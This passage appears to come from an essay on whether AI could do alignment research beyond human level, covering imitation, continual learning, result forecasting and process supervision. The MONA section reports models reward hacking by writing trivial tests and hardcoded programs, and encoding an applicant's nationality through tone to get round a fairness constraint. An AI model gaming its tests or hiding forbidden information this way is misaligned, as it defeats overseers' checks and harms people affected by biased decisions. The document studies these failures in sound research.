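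The model therefore had both facts it needed but still failed to combine them about two-thirds of the time. Rephrasing the single facts raised the score only to 37%, but letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that the written step turns generalisation into selection, because the model can look up one expert's fact and then the other's. This should help current models, which routinely write out their reasoning.

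All three routes start from something at least one expert already knew. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", in which a model would gain an ability that no expert has and that doesn't come from combining what several experts know.

### What the three routes offer alignment research

Denoising should help with ordinary slips, such as a bug in the analysis code or a misread graph, because many more people have written about code and graphs than about alignment, and they make different mistakes. It should help less with views specific to alignment. The field is small, so there are few opinions to average, and many of its researchers read the same papers and experiment on the same models. If none of the available models can hide a plan for long, researchers may all overrate the same detection method.

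Unpublished failures also distort the vote. Suppose 20 teams try a method that is meant to make models more honest but has no effect. Two get promising results by luck and publish them, and the other 18 move on without publishing. The training text then contains two successes and no failures. A low temperature can't supply the missing results, so it will make the model repeat the published conclusion more reliably.

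Selection looks more useful. Few alignment researchers are expert statisticians, but statisticians have written a lot about how to design and analyse experiments. A model that applies their skill to every alignment experiment might do better empirical work than most of the field without having any new ideas. Selection depends on the better experts writing more of the text, which is likely in statistics because the subject has proofs and known answers. But no one has yet seen how a much more capable model would behave, and the people who write most about it may be the most interested or the most confident, not necessarily the most accurate.

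Generalisation could also matter, because alignment draws on computer security, psychology, economics and other fields, and no one person has mastered them all. For example, a useful test for concealed aims in an AI system might combine a method from auditing with a finding from machine learning. The results for two-step facts suggest that models combine knowledge more easily when they have seen similar combinations before. But no one has produced a solved example of the hardest problem, which is aligning a system far more capable than the people overseeing it. The pieces needed to solve it may already exist in different fields, and a model could then in principle combine them. If a piece is missing, the model would need skill discovery.

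### Copying a learner without learning

People discover new things partly because research changes them. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current AI systems lack this ability. A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless someone has given it a memory.

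Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, makes the best case that imitation can't supply this ability. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he argues that copying what a learner does is different from copying how it learns. His main example is a deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games by trial and error. It starts by making random moves, and after every batch of experience it changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour.

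Byrnes imagines training a transformer to predict this program's moves over a million steps, as the program goes from random play to competence. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it choose the moves itself. He says it would not keep improving over the next ten million moves and end up playing far better than the program ever did in the record. The program improved by changing its weights millions of times. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing its input.

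An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search through every possible algorithm, find the one its teacher was running, and run it too. But training a transformer searches only among the functions a transformer can compute, and it settles on whichever best fits the teacher's moves. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will do after millions of steps is to run those steps. A developer who does that is no longer doing imitation learning.

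Byrnes had earlier made the same argument about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose developers stop its training at a rating of 2500, grandmaster level, and train a transformer on the entire history of its improvement. They then freeze the transformer's weights and have it continue improving from there. Byrnes was confident that the transformer could not reach 3500, well beyond any human, although AlphaZero would get there by playing millions more games.

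The results from Zhang and colleagues' chess models don't contradict him. The models gained 500 points all at once, from a vote over moves already in the data, and playing more games would not have made them stronger. Training a second model on the first one's games would probably add little, because nearly deterministic play leaves few scattered errors to remove.

Byrnes thinks language models are good at imitating an imaginary man called Joe as he is today, and also Joe after a month of learning introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics. But he thinks they can't imitate how Joe changes during that month, at least not well enough to imitate someone who spends years building a field that is missing from the training data. On this view, a perfect copy of Carlsmith's Bob would have all the research skill Bob had when the training data ended. After ten simulated years of work, it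 would have a long file of results but would still interpret them with the concepts Bob had at the start.

Byrnes says his post does not imply that language models are stupid or can't scale to superintelligence. When a reader objected that current models are also trained with reinforcement learning, he agreed that he had mixed several of his beliefs together.

### Would a good enough imitation learn too?

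A researcher whose safety proposal relied on imitation replied to Byrnes that people learn, so a sufficiently accurate imitation of a person should also learn. Byrnes answered that one could equally say that a sufficiently accurate imitation of AlphaZero should learn. The researcher agreed that present methods would fail this test in chess but expected future methods to pass it if the imitator could use a chess simulator and play about as many games as AlphaZero does.

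Byrnes's opponent was imagining a system whose weights change while it works, with imitation training used to find out how they should change. Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle. Observing a person could show developers which learning algorithm to choose from a family of them, but the developers would first have to write down a family that includes an algorithm that learns as people do. The opponent's reply therefore refutes the claim that imitation can never capture learning, but it offers little to a developer who has only a language model with frozen weights.

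Adding another kind of learning to get past the ceiling also raises a safety concern. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. A system that also learns in another way is no longer a pure imitator, so developers can't assume that the argument still applies to it.

One commenter on Byrnes's post thought the limit it describes comes from the transformer's architecture, whatever kind of training set the weights. A transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, so the number of learning steps it can carry out in one pass is at most proportional to the number of layers, however long the text. If the commenter is right, reinforcement learning can give a model new skills during training, but once the developers freeze the weights, the model can again learn only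 from its context.

### Evidence from context windows and memory files

Language models learn something from their context window, the text they can take into account at one time. Byrnes cites 2022 work by von Oswald and colleagues showing that a transformer can imitate a few weight updates this way. He accepts that future models might match what a group of human geniuses could learn in a minute, but he doubts they could match what people learn over months and years.

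A critic replied that a model can write notes to itself, such as a reminder of where to look first when a certain bug appears. Writing also lets a model reason through many more steps than its fixed number of layers allows in a single pass, because each pass produces a token that the next pass can build on.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which developers remove everything connected with linear algebra from the training data, train a new model, and put several linear algebra textbooks into its context window. He predicts that the model would fail at hard questions the textbooks don't answer directly. The concepts in linear algebra explain one another, so a sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who doesn't understand matrices. A student learns these concepts over weeks, as her brain changes. The model has to make sense of the textbooks afresh for each token it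 writes, and Byrnes thinks that taking notes would only give it more text to make sense of.

The critic agreed that current models would fail this test, but thought later ones might learn to write explanations unusually well suited to themselves, which would let their early layers pick up a new concept quickly. Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes is right that more text isn't the same as more understanding. But people needing weeks to learn linear algebra doesn't show that learning it takes more steps than a large network has layers, and his argument depends on some such limit.

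Several experiments have tried to show a frozen model learning by methods it copied from a teacher. A reader of Byrnes's post cited *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, in which the student appeared to outperform the reinforcement learning agent whose history it had studied. Byrnes suspected that the student had seen much more of the teacher's training than the graph showed, and the reader conceded having misread the graph. Byrnes compared the student to someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat the final opponent in a video game, then does it in two. That person has learned how to beat the opponent but may have learned nothing about how to work out a strategy. He suggested cutting off the record while the teacher is still mediocre and checking whether the student keeps improving.

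Another reader reported a small success on a test of this kind. The task was to choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. The reader trained a small recurrent network to imitate 50 steps of a standard rule that tracks how each machine has done so far, and the network continued to learn correctly up to step 100. This is some evidence that imitation can capture a learning rule. But the rule is very simple, the network was not a transformer, and 50 extra steps are far fewer than a researcher would take over years of developing a new idea.

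Memory files are useful for stopping an AI researcher from repeating last week's failed experiment, but they have a similar limitation. Byrnes illustrates it by imagining an adult from 30,000 BC called Grog, who gets a database containing the knowledge of 1,000 textbooks and has to invent a cheaper laser scanner. Grog can look up any safety limit for pulsed lasers, but he doesn't know what a laser is, and he would need years of study before the database was much use to him. A language model has far more knowledge of existing subjects, but Byrnes expects it to be in Grog's position with a subject that nobody has invented yet.

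An agent that does well with a memory file may have been able to do the task from the start. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) presents Continual Learning Bench, a test that measures a system's initial ability separately from its improvement through experience and checks whether the improvement lasts when the environment changes. An automated alignment researcher would need a similar test, because good work in its first week is little evidence that its tenth week will be better.

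How much this matters depends on how many new concepts alignment research still needs. Byrnes's critic thought AI research in general might need few, since statistics, machine learning and related fields already have well-developed ideas and a lot of easy work left to do. Byrnes thinks models can complete eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new, because they have seen so much code that recombining it is enough. Recombining existing work is probably enough for much empirical alignment research too, but conceptual research is more likely to need ideas that aren't in the training text.

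Developers can also train a new model every few months on the latest research, including research that earlier models produced. A new idea can then get into the weights even if no model learns while it works. Byrnes doubts that language models on their own could keep inventing useful concepts and training one another on them. When a reader mentioned a recent system that had made progress in mathematics by a similar process, Byrnes pointed out that it relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs. No such program exists for most conceptual claims about alignment, so someone would have to judge which of a model's ideas were good enough to teach to the next one.

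## Can models forecast research results better than researchers can?

Choosing which of a model's ideas to test requires forecasting how the experiments would turn out, and those forecasts are easy to check once the results are in. Forecasting is also a test of Yudkowsky's point about results sections. If learning to predict scientific papers teaches a model how experiments tend to turn out, the model should be able to predict results it has never seen, possibly better than the researchers who run such experiments.

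### BrainBench

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each of 200 abstracts, keeping the background and methods but changing the main result. An increase might become a decrease, or two brain regions might swap roles. The test-taker has to pick the real abstract.

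The researchers computed each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the less surprising version as its choice. The models averaged 81.4% accuracy, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only the answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on an item raised human accuracy to 66.2%.

This is close to a pure test of next-token prediction, because base models did better than versions further trained for conversation. Models with seven billion parameters did about as well as larger ones, though they could hardly have designed any of the studies.

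Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the abstracts. A model has probably memorised a passage if it predicts the text well but a file-compression program can't shrink it much. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the test abstracts did not. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience, leaving out preprints and the test items, and it too beat the experts.

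The models don't seem to reach their answers the way neuroscientists do. The difficulty of items correlated strongly between models (0.75 on average) but only weakly between models and people (0.15). *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes models that were trained on scientific text written backwards and still did very well on BrainBench. It concludes that language models are general pattern learners, whether or not the patterns resemble human language.

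One weakness of BrainBench is that altering an abstract may leave traces that a model could detect without any knowledge of neuroscience. The models did much worse when given only the altered sentences, so clumsy wording is probably not the main explanation for their scores. A subtle mismatch between the new result and the rest of the abstract could still raise those scores. The test also supplies the right answer as one of two options, which researchers don't have when they plan an experiment.

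### Which of two AI ideas will work?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, in which the forecaster sees no results. Each item gives a research goal, defined by a set of benchmarks, and describes two ideas for reaching it, such as two methods of jailbreaking a language model (getting it to break its own rules). The forecaster must predict which idea did better on more of the benchmarks.

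Each pair of ideas came from a single paper at a leading AI conference, because scores from different papers may reflect different experimental settings. A language model extracted the ideas and their scores. Papers often describe rival methods briefly or unflatteringly, so the software looked up each rival's original paper and summarised the idea from that. Wen and colleagues dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, leaving 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Student annotators corrected the test pairs by hand.

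OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about 50% on these pairs, even with a search tool that found and summarised related papers. After the researchers trained it on the 6,000 older pairs, its score rose to 77%. The training was supervised, with no reinforcement learning. It used the same calculation as next-token prediction, with the name of the winning idea as the token to predict, but the winner was determined by an experiment rather than by a person's opinion of the two ideas.

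The comparison with people used 45 pairs from five topics in language processing, including alignment. Five researchers forecast each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and the majority decided. The majority got 22 pairs right (48.9%), and the model got 29 (64.4%). The best researchers on each topic, chosen with hindsight, got 27 in total (60.0%).

The model judged seven more pairs correctly than the majority and two more than the best individuals. With so few pairs, a 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 50% to 77%. The researchers might also have done better with more than nine minutes. But their poor results are believable, because each agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, and five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time. Their answers were so close to random that a majority vote couldn't gain much accuracy by combining them.

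Leaked answers are a bigger worry here than in most tests, because the results are public. In every test pair, at least one idea appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. A model could also score well by always picking the newer idea, because authors usually publish methods that beat older ones. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, and that adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't make the model more likely to pick them. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring the more mathematical idea. On the pairs where a shortcut gave the wrong answer, the system still averaged 68.5% accuracy, although it leaned somewhat towards complex and specialised ideas.

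The cleanest test used ideas that had never been online. Researchers in an earlier study had implemented 35 ideas, about half of them from a language model, and each took an average of 103 hours. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline, the standard method it was meant to improve on, and removed ties. The system correctly predicted which method would perform better in 21 of the remaining 33 pairs, or 63.6%. That is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

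### Later attempts to train research judgement

Researchers often call this kind of judgement "research taste", a sense of which problems to pursue and which methods to try. In 2026, researchers measured it in several ways and trained models for it using both prediction and reinforcement learning.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tried both supervised prediction and reinforcement learning on a model with only eight billion parameters. They used 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and counted a forecast as correct only if the model picked the right idea whichever order the pair was presented in. Random guessing scores 25% under that rule. Supervised prediction brought the model to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded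 the model for naming the right winner after writing out its reasoning, brought it to 71.4%.

These scores overstate how well the model would forecast the future, because the training and test ideas came from the same years. On newer leaderboards outside language processing, the supervised model scored 45.7%, the best reinforcement-learning version 49.1%, and GPT-5 46.0%. Reinforcement learning also did better on Wen and colleagues' test set, by 67.5% to 63.4%. Reinforcement learning may therefore teach something that transfers a little more widely.

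The models' written reasoning was less impressive. During training, one version stopped giving reasons and wrote only the answer. When Mule and colleagues penalised short responses, it repeated the same few sentences until the response was long enough. Another began justifying its choices by calling one idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Wen and colleagues had a similar problem with supervised training. When they trained GPT-4.1 to produce its own explanations before each answer, its accuracy was 48%, compared with 77% when it gave only the answer.

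*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning with a different target, citations. Given the titles and abstracts of two papers, the model predicts which paper has more citations. The researchers trained it on about 720,000 pairs of papers matched by field and date. The most accurate version was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4, and did as well on papers from the year after its training data ended. The researchers then used a smaller version to reward another model for proposing research ideas. Other language models usually rated that model's proposals higher after training than before, but nobody has carried out any of the new proposals.

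These projects suggest that the training target matters more than the choice between prediction and reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues trained their model by plain prediction, using experimental results as the answers, so it can in principle become better than every researcher at telling what works. The citation model was trained by reinforcement learning, but it learned what other researchers pay attention to. If alignment researchers neglect an important problem, a model that predicts citations perfectly will rank papers on that problem low.

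There is less evidence about alignment research specifically. According to *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Baig, Joren and Benton found that models were worse than experts at comparing AI safety proposals.

### Do models make the choices that researchers make?

In all of these tests, someone else supplied the options. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent would arrive at the same ideas and plans as human researchers given the same starting point. They used 152 papers chosen for talks at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and split each into three tasks. First, the agent had to propose an idea from the paper's references and a broad topic such as "Agent Safety". Next, it received the paper's actual idea and had to plan experiments for it. Finally, it received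 the idea, the plan and the findings, and had to write the paper.

A checklist for each task recorded what the authors had done. A language model compared the agent's work with the checklist and scored each item 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a miss. The final score was a weighted average of these. The agent scored 0.36 for experiment design and 0.65 for paper writing. For idea generation it scored 0.15 on average, or 0.29 counting only its closest idea for each paper. It often identified the same problem as the authors but rarely the same method. In experiment design it did best on the aims of the experiments and worst on the setup.

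These scores are low for a test of imitation. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that Si and colleagues chose because its training data ended before the papers appeared. Newer models may do better. But a model that had learned to reproduce how good researchers think should have scored higher, at least when it already had the authors' idea.

The scores are a much weaker measure of whether the research would be any good. Suppose 20 worthwhile projects could follow from the same set of references, and the authors carried out one of them. An agent or a second team of human researchers that proposed any of the other 19 would get few points. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) shows how much people differ. In a small pilot, participants chose between a direction that a paper's authors had recommended for future work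 and a plausible alternative from a similar paper. They picked the authors' direction only 61% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues had six models write over 90,000 research proposals using only literature up to 2025, then compared the proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The human papers matched each other on only 11% to 14% of their content, with rarer matches given more weight. The models' proposals matched the human papers at about 18% of that rate, so variation among researchers doesn't fully explain the difference. But matching human ideas was a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the most human ideas and received the lowest ratings from expert reviewers.

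The same reviewers provide the best evidence that unusual proposals are worse. They rated 192 documents for expected success, from 0 to 100, without being told which were AI proposals and which were published papers. The papers averaged 71, AI proposals that matched a human paper averaged 54, and AI proposals that matched none averaged 47. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

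That conclusion seems too strong. The reviewers were guessing whether ideas would succeed, and the experts in the 2025 study did no better than chance at that kind of forecast. The published ideas had also been filtered for success, since failed projects often don't become papers. The reviewers identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, so the comparison was not very blind. Matched and unmatched proposals both scored 11 points below the papers in overall rating. The review is some evidence that current models' unusual ideas are worse on average, but finding out would require running the experiments.

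Si and colleagues also judged that 17 of 20 sampled agent ideas mainly combined pieces of the papers the agent had read, while none of the corresponding human ideas did. In an automated check of all the agent's ideas, the share was 78%. This finding matters more for new concepts. The agent's experiment plans relied on common models and standard metrics, and seldom introduced a metric made for the question. The agent came closest to the authors on papers that analyse existing systems (0.49) and was furthest from them on papers that propose new benchmarks or evaluations (0.18).

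### What a good forecaster would be worth

Even a moderately accurate forecaster could save a laboratory a lot of work. A laboratory might have 100 ideas for making models more honest, of which 10 would succeed. If a forecaster approves 77% of the good ideas and 23% of the bad ones, the laboratory can test only the approved ideas, running about 28 experiments to find nearly 8 of the 10 good ones. Choosing at random, it would need about 77 experiments to find as many.

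The same accuracy is much less useful for filtering the million ideas that Leike suggests sampling. If only 10 of the million are excellent, the forecaster will select about 8 of them, along with some 230,000 others. Its false positive rate would have to be far lower before it was practical to test every idea it selected.

A laboratory may not want to run only the experiments that a model predicts will succeed. Luo and colleagues point out that a result the model predicted with high confidence might be only an incremental advance, while one that contradicts the model's prediction could expose a gap or error in the literature. Measured by entropy, an experiment with even odds yields one bit of information on average, compared with 0.29 bits for an experiment with a 95% chance of one outcome. A laboratory could therefore also use a forecaster to find the experiments whose outcomes are least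 certain. This requires the model's confidence to track its accuracy, and on BrainBench the models were more often right when they were more confident.

Forecasting would do less for the conceptual side of alignment research. Wen and colleagues' system ranks ideas without explaining why one should work better than another, so researchers learn which method to try but gain no concept they can use on the next problem. Luo and colleagues expected human experts to keep providing explanations even if models take over the predictions.

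A forecaster also takes the measure of success as given. It might correctly predict that one training method will beat another on an honesty test, but this helps alignment only if the test detects dishonesty. To improve the test, someone has to notice a kind of deception it misses and work out how to measure it. Evidence from Si and colleagues suggests that AI agents fall furthest short of human researchers when designing new evaluations.

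## Does supervising each step keep a model near human level?

Wen and colleagues could train their forecaster because every experiment in their data had a result. Many decisions in alignment research have no such result. For example, a developer who wants to train a model to choose better which kind of deception to look for next will probably have to use somebody's opinion as the training signal. Process supervision turns such opinions into rewards by having a judge approve or reject each step.

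There is a simple argument that supervising each step keeps a model near human level. Suppose the model proposes a brilliant experiment that the judge doesn't understand. The judge rejects it, and training makes similar proposals rarer. Mediocre experiments that appeal to the judge become more common. Over many rounds, the model moves towards whatever the judge recognises as good research, and the reward pushes it no further.

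### Recognising a step and finding it

This argument limits the model to what the judge can recognise, which may be well above what the judge can produce. In Yudkowsky's list of primes, finding the factors takes many trial divisions, but checking them takes one multiplication. A mathematician can follow a proof in an afternoon that took someone else years to find. Leike's suggestion to sample many alignment ideas and pick the best relies on the same gap.

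A model can also search by proposing many possible next steps. If each proposal has only a 2% chance of being sound, 200 attempts will still include at least one sound step about 98% of the time, and the judge only has to pick it out. The approved steps can then form an argument that she would rarely find on her own. If an argument has ten steps and she would think of each one half the time, she would find the whole argument about once in a thousand attempts. But if a model suggests the steps and she can check them, she can follow the argument to the end.

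The supervisor's mistakes also accumulate over the steps of an argument. If 2% of the steps she approves contain a flaw, and the flaws are independent, an argument of 50 approved steps has only a 36% chance of being sound.

Checking a step is not always easier than finding it. Computers have worked out perfect play for chess positions with only a few pieces left, and some of the winning moves make no sense to grandmasters. The only known justification for such a move may be the full calculation, which is too long for a person to follow. A grandmaster who approved or rejected moves one at a time would train a model to avoid such moves.

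A colleague can usually check a correction to the analysis code, but predicting whether a line of research will succeed is much harder. The researchers in Wen and colleagues' study predicted this no better than chance, so a model trained on their approval would have learned almost nothing about which ideas work.

### The original case for supervising process

Ought, a research organisation that worked on using machine learning to support reasoning, made the best-known early case for process supervision in *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022). It gave two arguments, without claiming that process supervision would produce the highest scores. The first was that many important tasks, including alignment research and forecasts several decades ahead, provide no usable outcomes. Ought said that outcome data for these tasks was "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather. The second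 was that process supervision is safer, because a system that gets no reward for outcomes has less reason to game the measure of them.

Ought compared a good process to the design of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold in space. Similarly, people could trust an AI system's answer to a medical question if they could see that it had found the relevant trials, discarded the badly designed ones and combined the rest sensibly.

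Ought conceded that end-to-end training, which adjusts a whole system to improve its final results, could almost always do better on any single metric. End-to-end systems had replaced earlier structured systems in both computer vision and language processing. This is a serious concession where a good metric exists. But if no one can measure whether a piece of conceptual alignment research is right, process supervision may have no outcome-trained competitor.

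### Two experiments on school mathematics

Mathematics problems have both steps and final answers, so researchers can compare the two kinds of supervision directly. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison on a natural-language task in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on about 7,000 grade-school word problems and tested it on 1,319 others. They counted wrong final answers and also had people check solutions that reached the right answer for bad reasoning.

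The researchers mainly compared imitation training on solutions written by people with reinforcement learning on final answers alone. Each model produced 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model that scores solutions. They trained one reward model on final answers and another on human judgements of each step.

| How the model learned | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
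|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |

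The methods differed little in final answers but more in reasoning. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model gave the right answer, 12, but wrote in its reasoning that "there are 2 days in a day". Training on final answers did not penalize that statement. The figures for flawed reasoning are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and the annotators often disagreed.

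The reward model trained on final answers was good at judging steps. Its scores matched human judgements of individual steps 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the final-answer labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They cautioned that the finding might be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers. In other fields, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when a model manipulates users into saying they are satisfied.

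Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that step supervision had a clear advantage in final answers as well. They used harder problems, from a collection called MATH, and models built on GPT-4. Human labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral until they reached the first mistake. The researchers collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions and used them to train a reward model. For each of 500 test problems, that model picked the best of up to 1,860 solutions.

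The step-trained reward model picked correct solutions 78.2% of the time. A later review, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), estimates the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the models could not have seen, the step-trained reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained one 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

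The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, while Lightman and colleagues had them for nearly 50 times as many. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues used their large reward model as the labeller so that they could compare different kinds of label on the same solutions. Step labels did better at every amount of data, but a small number of them did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which is consistent with the earlier result. Lightman and colleagues attributed the advantage of step labels to more precise feedback. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so showing where the error is adds more information than labelling the whole solution "wrong".

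These results support the point about search. Lightman and colleagues report that the step-trained model regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the underlying model solved only a few per cent of the time. But they didn't train the underlying model on the step-trained model's rewards, so the experiment measures how well a judge can choose among solutions and doesn't test how much process supervision can improve the model that writes them.

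Neither experiment tests whether a model can surpass its judges, because people could follow every step. Lightman and colleagues also gave their labellers the correct final answers, partly to help them notice their own misunderstandings, and mostly showed them convincing solutions that an automatic check had already marked as wrong. Someone judging an argument about whether a future model will deceive its developers has no comparable answer key.

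### Where step labels come from now

Labelling hundreds of thousands of steps by hand is expensive, and *StepWiser* (2025) describes it as generally infeasible for larger and more difficult datasets. Researchers have since focused on generating the labels automatically. In a common method, a model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed from the fourth step but only one of 16 succeeds from the fifth, the fifth step probably contains a mistake.

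The quality of these labels is less clear. The survey *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a version using tree search has outperformed human annotation in mathematics, and that weaker models can label data for stronger ones. But *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared three sources of labels on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in solutions. Human labels did best, with only 264,000 examples. Labels from a language model acting as judge came second, with 860,000, and repeated completion came last, with the most data. One likely reason is that a model can recover from a bad step and still reach the right answer, so the bad step gets a good score.

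Automatic labels also mean that step supervision is no longer limited by what a human judge understands. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes that the repeated-completion estimate is still tied to the final answer. A step scores well if it tends to lead to the correct answer, whether or not anyone understands why. The method therefore works only for problems whose answers someone already knows or can check.

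Work from 2026 is mixed on whether step rewards are worth using. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports that reward models for steps have improved reasoning more than those for outcomes, particularly in mathematics, but are harder to build. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) tested both kinds of reward on a model with half a billion parameters. Step rewards improved accuracy, with a gap of about 10 points between the two kinds, but they could also make the reasoning unstable. The gap amounts to only four or five of the 45 test problems, and each result comes from a single training run.

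*ConsensusBench* (2026) reports that methods that reward the whole solution for its outcome now dominate the training of reasoning models. The paper argues that step reward models are expensive, often work poorly on unfamiliar kinds of step, and can reward a step for agreeing with an annotated solution even when it contributes nothing to the answer. A model can also learn to exploit them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a step reward model is itself a trained model making predictions, and proposes replacing it with checks that a program can carry out.

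Programs can check whether a line of code returns the right type of value, but not whether an experiment was worth running. Most steps in a research project are similarly hard to judge individually. The same paper notes that even for ordinary AI agents, it is often unclear whether an individual action was correct, so researchers estimate this from how the task turned out.

### Approval without outcomes

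A judge's approval at each step does not necessarily keep a model within the judge's understanding. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits a step with its own reward and with the rewards that follow:

ordinary credit = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

where γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A model can therefore learn to take an early step because it makes a later reward easier to get, even if the judge sees nothing special in that step.

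Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed removing the later rewards from the calculation. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because training credits each step only with the reward it earns at the time. The approval is far-sighted, because an overseer estimates how useful the step will be later and adds that estimate to the reward:

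MONA credit = reward now + overseer's approval now

In one of their test environments, a small version of Google's Gemini model solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which another model scored for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote a program and earned a reward based on how many of those tests the program passed. One problem was to write a program that decides whether a triangle is isosceles. A model could cheat by writing ten correct tests whose answers are all "True", and then a program that always returns "True".

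With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests of this kind. Its measured reward went up, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward and wrote better programs, although both methods used the same scores. The MONA model also tried cheating during training, but writing an easy test earned no extra reward at that step, so training didn't reinforce the plan. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers first had to prompt the model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave it room to improve.

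MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the same environment, the model could write a program that only lists the expected answer to each test. Developers have to keep the steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate, which may be difficult for a very capable system.

A model trained with MONA also misses good plans that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to get with MONA. Because of this drawback, they don't recommend MONA for current systems, where developers can usually still detect and correct cheating.

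Even so, MONA's limit is higher than imitation's. Suppose an expert chooses at random among three experiments, and would then complete the project successfully 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, depending on the choice. The expert succeeds 40% of the time on average, as would a perfect imitator. If the overseer knows these figures and bases approval on them, a MONA model learns to pick the third experiment and succeeds at least 60% of the time, because its later choices are also at least as good as the expert's. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with approval of this kind and perfect training, MONA always does at least as well as the expert. The proof assumes that the overseer knows how well each option would turn out if the expert continued from there, which the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study were bad at predicting.

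Overseers could get help with these predictions. The approval could come from a prediction market or a whole research project, as long as it doesn't depend on what happened after the model acted. A team could debate a proposed alignment experiment for a week before approving it, but if the experiment worked, the team could not raise the reward afterwards. The overseer could also consult a model that forecasts results better than people do. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that a good predictor might approve a plan because it predicts that the plan will score well by cheating.

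The MONA paper also tested approval that depends on outcomes. In a second environment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The data rewarded decisions based on nationality. When a frozen model completed the task and its result served as the approval, the model being trained learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. Automatic step labels in mathematics rely on the same kind of calculation. They can take a model beyond what its judges understand, but they lose MONA's safety benefit.

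### Students that outperform their supervisors

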